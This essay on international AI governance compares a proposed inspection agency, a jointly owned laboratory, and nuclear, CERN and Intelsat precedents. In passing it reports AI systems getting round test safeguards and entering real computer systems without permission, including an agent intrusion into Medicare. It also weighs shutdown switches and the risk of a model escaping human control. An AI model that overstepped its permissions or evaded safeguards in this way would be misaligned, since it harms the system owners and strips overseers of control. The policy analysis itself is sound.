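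WAICO's founding documents contain principles that minorities could cite. Its members say they follow the purposes of the UN Charter, which include encouraging respect for human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion. They also promise ethical and trustworthy AI. The Council could act on these commitments by refusing to fund systems that single out an ethnic group. However, Magliveras describes no way for an individual or a community to bring a complaint, and the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters.

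Western-led bodies do not necessarily protect minorities better in practice. Magliveras wrote in August that no state had ratified the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, and that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it. The UK's AI Security Institute no longer treats bias as a priority. But a minority can at least ask a government to honour a human rights commitment about AI, and it has less basis for such a demand when an organisation leaves these questions to each state.

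### China's rules at home

China has regulated AI earlier and in more detail than the United States federal government. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. They must also take steps against discrimination, including on grounds of ethnicity and belief. Chinese regulators' experience could be useful to countries writing their first AI law.

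The same measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. Regulators could learn from China both how to check a chatbot for fraud and how to stop it from criticising the government. Later tests of Chinese models provide some evidence of how much such rules affect the answers foreign users receive.

China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, is a more serious problem for its credibility. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police there used to collect personal data and investigate people whom a computer system had flagged as suspicious, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects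 these findings and says its policies are measures against terrorism. A ban on ethnic discrimination by chatbots did not prevent any of this, because the police themselves were using the technology.

The measures also leave a gap for WAICO's other members, because they do not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad, or a model that it has not released to the public. They do not protect a Kenyan who uses such a service. China could offer its partners the same security assessments and incident reports that it requires at home, and WAICO's Council would be an obvious place to agree on them.

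## An international inspection agency, from the Baruch Plan to the 2026 Call for Control

WAICO's agreement gives no member the right to check what another member's companies are building. An inspection agency would have that right. Governments first debated creating such an agency for nuclear technology in 1946, and in September 2026 Norway and Finland asked UN members to explore one for AI.

### What the United States offered in 1946

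On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the UN's Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with uranium mining. It would license safer work, such as making radioactive materials for hospitals, and its inspectors could look for secret nuclear plants in any country.

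The reason for ownership came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials and scientists had written that March. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant has to judge what the owner intends. If only the authority could legally run such plants, any national one would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

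Baruch added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union had a lot to lose from this clause because it was usually outvoted in the Security Council, where the veto was its main protection. The United States arguably had little to gain from the clause, since punishing a great power for building bombs would probably have meant war however the Council voted.

The order of the steps caused just as much trouble. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Until then the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb programme, while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing stocks before setting up any system of control.

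In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a history of the Baruch Plan by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. The review also cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who think the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a rival will not regard an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This is a problem for any AI treaty that freezes development at today's level, because the United States has far more AI computing power than China.

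Zaidi and Dafoe also found some reason for hope. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon of the time, an idea that would have seemed naive a few years earlier. A shock can make ambitious proposals respectable for a while, although in this case governments did not agree in time.

### How the IAEA differs

The IAEA began work in 1957 with a much more modest role. Countries own their reactors and fuel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras to check that nothing has gone missing.

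The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and does not subject them to the same inspections as other members. If the IAEA's board finds that another country has broken the rules, it can report the case to the Security Council, where the same five have vetoes. The system that governments eventually accepted has no international ownership, keeps the veto and does not disarm the strongest states first.

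The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a mixed record. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA then obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agree to them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the early 1960s.

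Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible because the two superpowers could already destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might accept an AI agency for a similar reason, if it mostly restrained other countries. Critics say the nuclear regime divides the world into two classes of state, and the review reports the same worry about plans for an AI "club" of advanced countries. Such an agency could reduce the danger from AI for a country like Kenya, but it could also make that country's dependence on the two powers permanent.

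### The three demands of the Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his motive to the news agency NTB by saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September during the UN General Assembly.

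*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, is less than a page long. It cites recent cases of AI systems that got round test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission, and then makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
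2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

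The demands are somewhat vague. The leaders address their demand for mandatory testing to companies and do not say who would enforce it. Testing before release might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not released that model. Governments could also "explore" an institution for years without creating one.

The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. But Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all three. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' appeals for coordination but said practical solutions were urgently needed.

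### Who signed it

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day.

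Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Romania, which had not been among the first signatories, sent its foreign minister. Attendance alone does not prove that all 31 countries support the proposed institution. Experts from interested countries were to discuss possible international mechanisms next, Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reported.

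The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were missing from the first list. France later launched the Paris Call, and the British prime minister took part in the meeting that produced it, so neither government objects to international cooperation on AI safety in general. Britain also wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The absence of the United States and China is more serious, because an inspection agency that could not enter either country would miss most frontier AI.

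The signatories do have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips, and the EU can set conditions on access to its market. The group is also more varied than the Western alliances, since three of its members, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, also signed WAICO's founding agreement.

Support for an agreement has continued to grow inside the EU. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. António Guterres welcomed the Call and in November asked states to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year. But Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte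 der Menschheit"* found no evidence of American or Chinese commitments.

### How an AI agency could work

The agency would first need to know where the computing power is. Each state could declare its large data centres, the number of advanced chips they contain, and any training run above a set size. Chipmakers could report their sales separately. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 chips to a country that declared only 150,000, the agency would ask about the other 50,000.

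Training compute can be measured in operations, or single arithmetic steps. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 1,000 chips or five years on 16. A rule that covers only the largest data centres would miss a 1,000-chip facility that could finish such a run in a month.

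Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, so the agency would also need capability thresholds. Evaluators might test whether a model can take over a simulated company network, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos Preview. If the model exceeded an agreed level, its developer would have to add safeguards or the agency would convene its members.

Setting that level requires many tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If the threshold were 50%, two honest laboratories could disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

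Inspectors would then check the declarations. They could count chips and compare serial numbers, but would also need to know what the chips had been used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in 2023. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights and records the data. Inspectors choose a stretch of training between two copies, repeat it and see whether they get the same result. If the developer has lied about what it was training, the results should not match.

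Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one of the misused chips. With 300 chips, the chance rises to 95%. But sampling works only if inspectors can tell when a chip has been misused, and it cannot detect chips at undeclared sites.

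### Certifying countries instead of companies

An agency might not need to inspect companies itself. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator applied them to companies, much as ICAO audits national aviation authorities.

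Trade limits would give governments a reason to comply even if they did not care about the standards themselves, because their exporters could lose business. Members would refuse to import goods produced with the help of AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to such jurisdictions.

This arrangement leaves more room for cultural difference than a single global regulator would. Indonesia and Brazil could both meet a minimum standard on dangerous hacking ability while keeping different rules on religious content. However, the standards would have to cover only risks that cross borders. If members added rules about acceptable speech or family life, they could use the threat of lost trade to impose their own values on weaker countries.

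Poor countries might also fail for lack of money or trained staff. A regulator in Lesotho could have good intentions but no one able to evaluate a model, and trade limits would then punish the country for being poor. The Call's second demand, access to expertise in every region, would have to be met before any such penalties were imposed.

The trade limits would work best against middle-sized countries that need foreign customers and chips, and would be much harder to use against the United States. If European countries refused American AI, their own businesses would lose the models they rely on, and Washington could respond by restricting chip exports. Members might certify the United States regardless of how well it applied the standards, and other countries would then have little reason to respect the certificate.

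### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, published a far stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable AI until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's models.

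The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that many existing models exceed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would be legal if monitored. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a facility that inspectors could monitor.

A limit of 16 chips is low for a rule aimed at superintelligence, since 16 chips would need five years to complete a training run of the prohibited size. But Ho and colleagues cited an estimate that training costs fall tenfold every two years, which explains the caution. After four years at that rate, developers would need only a hundredth of the compute to get the same performance, and 16 chips could reach it in 18 days.

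MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Governments would have to monitor what scientists study as well as what data centres run, and an authoritarian government could use that power against researchers it disliked. Such monitoring may be worth the risk if MIRI is right about the danger, but it gives anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or controllable a strong reason to reject the treaty.

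MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Like the Baruch Plan, a freeze would also preserve an American lead, in this case in chips and models, so China would probably ask for something in return, such as access to American models or an end to chip controls.

### Whether a penalty can stop a race

Inspections matter most if each government wants to restrain AI but fears that the other will cheat. The table gives invented payoffs for the United States and China, with the American payoff first.

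| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although restraint by both would have given them 3 each.

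Now suppose an agency catches a cheating country with probability *p*, and a country that is caught suffers a penalty of 2. If the other country restrains itself, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, which is less than the 3 from restraint when *p* is greater than 0.5. If the other country races, racing too is worth 2 − 2*p* on average, which is less than the 1 from restraint under the same condition. So inspectors need to catch cheats only slightly more than half the time to make restraint the better choice for both countries.

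The larger the penalty, the smaller the share of cheats inspectors need to catch. With a penalty of 4, they would need to catch only a quarter. With a penalty of 1, even perfect detection would not make cheating clearly worse than complying. Inspections will not deter cheating if the agency's members do not act on the violations it finds.

False alarms weaken the deterrent too. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *f*, and it suffers the same penalty as a cheat. Restraint is then worth 3 − 2*f*, and *p* has to exceed *f* by more than 0.5. Inspectors who caught 70% of cheats but accused 30% of honest countries would fail this test.

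Faster AI progress also makes an agreement harder to enforce, even if the inspectors are no worse at their job, because they have less time to catch a secret project. If they have a 25% chance of catching it each year, they have a 58% chance of catching it within three years, but only a 25% chance if the cheating country needs just one year to finish.

The most serious difficulty is how much a country could gain by cheating. If superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, as Aschenbrenner argued, being the only one to cheat might be worth 8 instead of 4. If inspectors caught 90% of cheats, the penalty would then have to be more than 5.5 to deter cheating. Inspectors would also have to find the project before it succeeded, because a country that already had the advantage might be too powerful to punish.

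If leaders believe that racing could end in disaster even for the winner, the problem becomes easier. Suppose that danger reduces the value of cheating while the other country complies to only 2.5. Each country would then prefer restraint if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would do the same, even without the threat of a penalty. Inspectors would still be useful, mainly to reassure each government that the other was keeping its word. Washington and Beijing may therefore learn more from shared research on the dangers than from negotiating punishments, at least at first.

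They could also divide the agreement into small steps, which would avoid the 1946 quarrel over who should go first. Each side might open one data centre to inspectors, then five, then all of them. If one side cheated early, the other would have given up very little.

Some strategists would do without an agency. The nuclear review describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), who expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. But a government would still have to know what its rival was doing, and if it misjudged this and attacked a data centre, it might start a war. Inspectors could correct the misjudgement before anyone acted on it.

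### Counting chips is easier than counting models

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb. Its inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a country that gives some away has less left. A trained model, however, is a file that is very easy to copy, so a single leak can put it beyond any inspector's reach. The review notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent of this risk.

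Chips are more like uranium because they are physical and very few companies can make them. But they do not give off radiation, so border detectors cannot find them. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips might draw about 140 megawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. One with 1,000 chips needs about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

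Small models will therefore be hard to police whatever the treaty says. An agency could still usefully inspect the largest developers, who train the most capable models first and run huge numbers of agents. Inspectors may not be able to prevent a dangerous ability from eventually spreading, but they could give everyone else a year or two to repair software and prepare defences.

Researchers disagree about how much inspectors could verify. According to the review, Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), he and his colleagues identified six largely independent approaches, all of which a cheating country would have to defeat. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring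 devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

Much of the hardware still needs development, and chips already in use may lack the right features. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner. OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare intrusion for 29 days before the company told Australia, and an employee with a protected way to contact an international agency could have shortened that delay.

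### Inspections and secrets

A data centre may hold a company's model weights that may be worth billions of dollars, and a government may use the same centre for intelligence work. Inspectors could steal secrets from both, or a hostile state could recruit inspectors to do so. The review cites Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that countries could share simple safety technologies fairly easily, but sharing more complex ones required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust. AI is complex, and the United States and China trust each other very little.

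Arms control inspectors dealt with a similar problem under the New START treaty, when American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. AI inspectors could use a sealed device that reported only whether a training run had stayed under the limit. Both countries would have to be confident that it contained no hidden transmitter, so they might need to design and build it together.

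Secrecy may also protect companies less than they think. The review cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies obtained important information from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. If Chinese spies can already enter American AI laboratories, as Aschenbrenner claimed, inspections would expose fewer remaining secrets. Inspections would pose a bigger risk to companies with good security, which could reasonably ask for limits on what inspectors may copy or take away.

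### A treaty or the laws that already exist

Kerry and colleagues think only networked and distributed cooperation can keep up with AI. A treaty that opens every large data centre to inspectors would certainly take time, but treaties are not always slow. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests, although years of failed talks had come before it.

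Governments could also begin with a general agreement and add stricter parts later. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues for a convention because governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from some AI risks without cooperating. To protect the ozone layer, governments adopted a framework with few obligations in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, two years later. By then they had good evidence of the damage, and industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals. AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models.

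AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, regards the effort as a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that politicians were losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking, and to hold developers liable. If chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, he said, the irresponsible behaviour would soon end.

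Spielkamp is right that governments have not used all the power they already have. Australian police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach, though they needed no treaty to do so. Prosecuting a company for what its agents do could also make other developers more careful within months. Governments can prosecute while they negotiate, and the cases would help them decide what an international agency should require.

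But his proposal depends on the country that hosts the company. The EU can fine an American developer for what it does in Europe, but only American officials can easily arrest its chief executive, and neither the EU nor the US could do much about a Chinese military laboratory. The proposal also would not stop a race between governments. In the example, a country that restrains its own companies while its rival races ends up with 1, the worst result in the table. Strict enforcement at home would reduce accidents and negligence, but a government that feared falling behind would be tempted to relax enforcement unless it could check what its rival was doing.

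## A jointly owned AI laboratory

With inspections, the United States and China could keep their own AI projects. Under other proposals, states would build frontier AI together in a jointly owned laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. He said "I think so" and added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

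People often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase. Who controls frontier AI depends mostly on whether anyone else may build it. A research centre modelled on CERN would work alongside private companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. In a project modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, a US-led coalition would be in charge and its members would ban rival projects at home.

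### A research centre like CERN

After the Second World War, large particle accelerators were too expensive for any one European country. CERN's *The convention is complete* recounts that twelve states, including the United Kingdom, unanimously approved a treaty to create a shared laboratory, and that the treaty took effect in 1954.

Each CERN member pays according to its national income but has one vote in the governing Council. The original treaty, published as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960), limited any state's contribution to 25% of the cost of the basic programme. With twelve members, a country could therefore pay a quarter of the cost and have about 8% of the votes. Rich countries could accept this because other members gained no power over them by outvoting them on an accelerator.

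CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results, but it lets members withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. A frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its model weights secret, and its members' armed forces would want to use its models. It would also have much richer private competitors, which CERN never had. If it studied only safety, it would need privileged access to those companies' models, as Chatham House points out, and would depend on their goodwill, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

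A modest version is already under way. On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that a consortium of states will own. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports resources of more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners, partly as computing time and engineering help. The states may add 100 million chip-hours a year, the equivalent of 11,400 chips running continuously. The laboratory will work on models of the physical world and tools for science, and should open in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The laboratory may give European researchers an alternative to American employers, but it will not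 limit AI development elsewhere.

### MAGIC and its monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues want one highly secure facility to be the only place in the world where anyone may train advanced AI. Member states would make cloud-computing companies block training runs elsewhere that exceed a set limit, with 10<sup>24</sup> operations as the suggested figure. They would also restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out. Specialised systems, such as those that detect fraud or read medical scans, would remain legal.

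The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and redesign them so that researchers could understand them and limit what they do. It would build more capable models only after proving these safe. Its computers would have no internet connection, and staff who leaked secrets could go to prison. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific advances such as new medicines.

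Someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough to move on, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which also supports MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but how democratic that oversight was would depend on who voted and how much each vote counted. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

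Even if MAGIC had a monopoly, governments would still have to check that nobody else was training a forbidden model. MAGIC therefore needs most of what an inspection agency needs, as well as a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) therefore pairs an agency that monitors compute with a single facility for frontier training. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an online essay, argues that campaigners should push for the agency rather than the facility.

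### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, think a commercial precedent fits AGI better because they expect it to be mainly a commercial technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the satellite network came about.

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite network. The telephone company AT&T was already planning one, but U.S. officials expected it to serve mainly rich countries. The officials wanted to reach developing countries too, partly to keep them from becoming communist. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other nations.

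The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members contributed capital and paid for the service. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technology, and their companies could compete for contracts. Votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

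For important decisions, the United States also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members, which meant winning some European votes. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then overrule all of Europe on these matters.

European governments accepted these terms because they had no comparable technology and the United States had promised to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent agreements of 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the network. By then the satellites had covered every continent for four years. COMSAT later handed over management to Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

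Intelsat's founders could keep their most sensitive technology to themselves. Armed forces built separate satellites for secret communications, and American export rules kept some military know-how from Intelsat. Civilian and military uses of AI are harder to separate, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. The US government also controlled the rockets, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the chips. AI models are easier to steal than satellites, because a thief only has to copy the files.

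### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by MacAskill, sets out a draft treaty based on the precedent, though he is sure many of its details are wrong. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four have essential parts of the chip industry. China and Taiwan could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

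The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would split 15%. Later members could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the models.

Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's, and a run of that size would take 100,000 H100 chips about 290 days. EFAI could not reach it on such chips even if it used five years of its public computing time to train a single model. Non-members that respected the limit would get a share of the profits and cheap but restricted access to the models. Those that broke it would lose all trade in AI and related products.

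In return for sharing control, the United States would get foreign researchers, help with the costs and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. MacAskill admits that such threats are far outside current politics, but thinks this could change if leaders believed that AGI was close. For now, an American president who rejects "globalist regulation" is unlikely to give other countries a say in whether to train a model, even if the United States held 52% of the votes.

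### Votes that suit both large and small members

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that powerful states are more willing to join when votes reflect their size or contribution. In the fusion project ITER, for example, the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. The overview also says that the United States did not join the International Seabed Authority, which manages deep-sea mining, partly because the Authority had no weighted voting. But the overview is a rough note that relies heavily on conversations with language models, and American objections to the seabed rules went well beyond voting.

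Suppose votes are weighted so that the United States has 40%, Japan 20%, Germany and the United Kingdom 15% each, and Kenya 10%. If a decision needs 60%, the other four can together overrule the United States, for example to publish the weights of a model that Washington wants to keep secret. If a decision needs two-thirds, their 60% is too little and the United States has a veto. Congress would be far more likely to pay for a laboratory if the United States had this veto.

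The veto would not let the United States govern alone. Even with Japan it would have only 60%, so it would need at least two partners. But the higher threshold weakens Kenya. The other four members can divide between yes and no in 16 ways. Kenya's vote decides the result in three of them at a 60% threshold, but at two-thirds it does so only when the United States and Japan are in favour and the two European countries are against.

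If the other members wanted to cut off Kenya's hospitals, their 90% of the votes would be enough at either threshold. A threshold above 90% would protect Kenya, but it would also give every member a veto and might paralyse the laboratory. Counting countries as well as votes would be better. If a decision also needed two-thirds of the members, four of the five would have to agree, and Kenya could stop it with one ally. The treaty could also exempt some matters, such as access to essential services, from voting altogether.

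MacAskill's plan uses a double count of this kind. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model or setting limits on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. This would be a real check on Washington, but Kenya, which is not a founder, would get very little from it. Kenya's part of the 10% reserve would be less than 0.1% of the shares, and a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill concedes that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

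The draft treaty also has a loophole that could give the United States a two-thirds majority alone. Companies could buy shares from the 23% set aside for later members, but would get no votes. If they bought the full 23% and those votes lapsed, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. A requirement that six founders consent would still stop it from deciding alone, but this appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan and not in the treaty's voting rule.

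The right to leave also protected small members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes an adviser to the US State Department who thought this right would discourage large members from abusing their votes. It would work well for a laboratory like CERN. But a country that left a laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced AI could not get that AI elsewhere, so its threat to leave would put little pressure on large members.

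### One laboratory or several

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues that merging the leading projects into one secure and transparent project would have many benefits. The merger would end the race between them, and staff could spend months on a safety problem without fearing that a competitor would overtake them.

Making a jointly owned laboratory the world's only advanced one would also remove the competitors who could resist misuse of the technology. If a faction captured the laboratory, nobody else would have comparable AI. Its director would have enormous power even without planning a coup, because every government would depend on the director's staff to say what the models could do.

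Whether a joint laboratory concentrates power depends on what would exist without it. MacAskill's coalition would spread power more widely than a project run by the US government alone, because other countries could block major decisions. But it would concentrate power more than several well-regulated companies would, which MacAskill names among his main doubts about his own proposal. *Preamble for LessWrong* introduces a rival plan that would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people around the world to buy shares in them. Having several companies would preserve some competition, but countries with little money to invest would again have little influence.

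A single laboratory could also spread its mistakes everywhere. Suppose each of three independent laboratories has a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw in its model. The chance that at least one of them releases a flawed model is 27%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. With one laboratory, there is a 10% chance that the only model is flawed. Three laboratories are safer if a flaw could let an attacker into hospital computers, because hospitals could switch to a model that worked. But if a single flawed model could escape human control and cause a global disaster, it is safer to have one laboratory.

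Supporters of MAGIC fear the global disaster, so their preference for one laboratory makes sense. But the figures make both arrangements look safer than they are. Rival laboratories copy each other's methods and would often miss the same flaws, and the pressure of a race could push each one's chance above 10%. A monopoly could become careless too, since no outside experts would have similar models and be able to correct it. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that more research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own research, though this would make secrets harder to keep.

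### Whether the safeguards would work

MacAskill's plan would put data centres with half of the computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. If Washington seized its half, the other founders could carry on with theirs, but only if they also had the model and people who knew how to run it. Each site would therefore need its own complete team. MAGIC would have only one site, so its members would have no other to fall back on. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, but that would give control of the building to one small state, which larger states could pressure.

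The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, if engineers can make this work, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. This protects a stored model well, since a thief would need to steal parts from six governments. It protects a model in use much less, because the data centre has to decrypt the weights to run it. A host government that sent in soldiers while the model was running might get a working copy. The rule would also let six other founders unlock the model without American consent, which Congress might refuse to accept.

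In case a host seized a data centre, every founder's leaders would have access to a switch that shuts the data centres down. If any one of them could use it alone, the project would be easy to disrupt. If each of nine switches had a 1% chance a year of being misused or hacked, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 8.6% a year. Requiring three leaders to act together would reduce that chance to below 0.01%, but would give the host more time to disconnect the switches.

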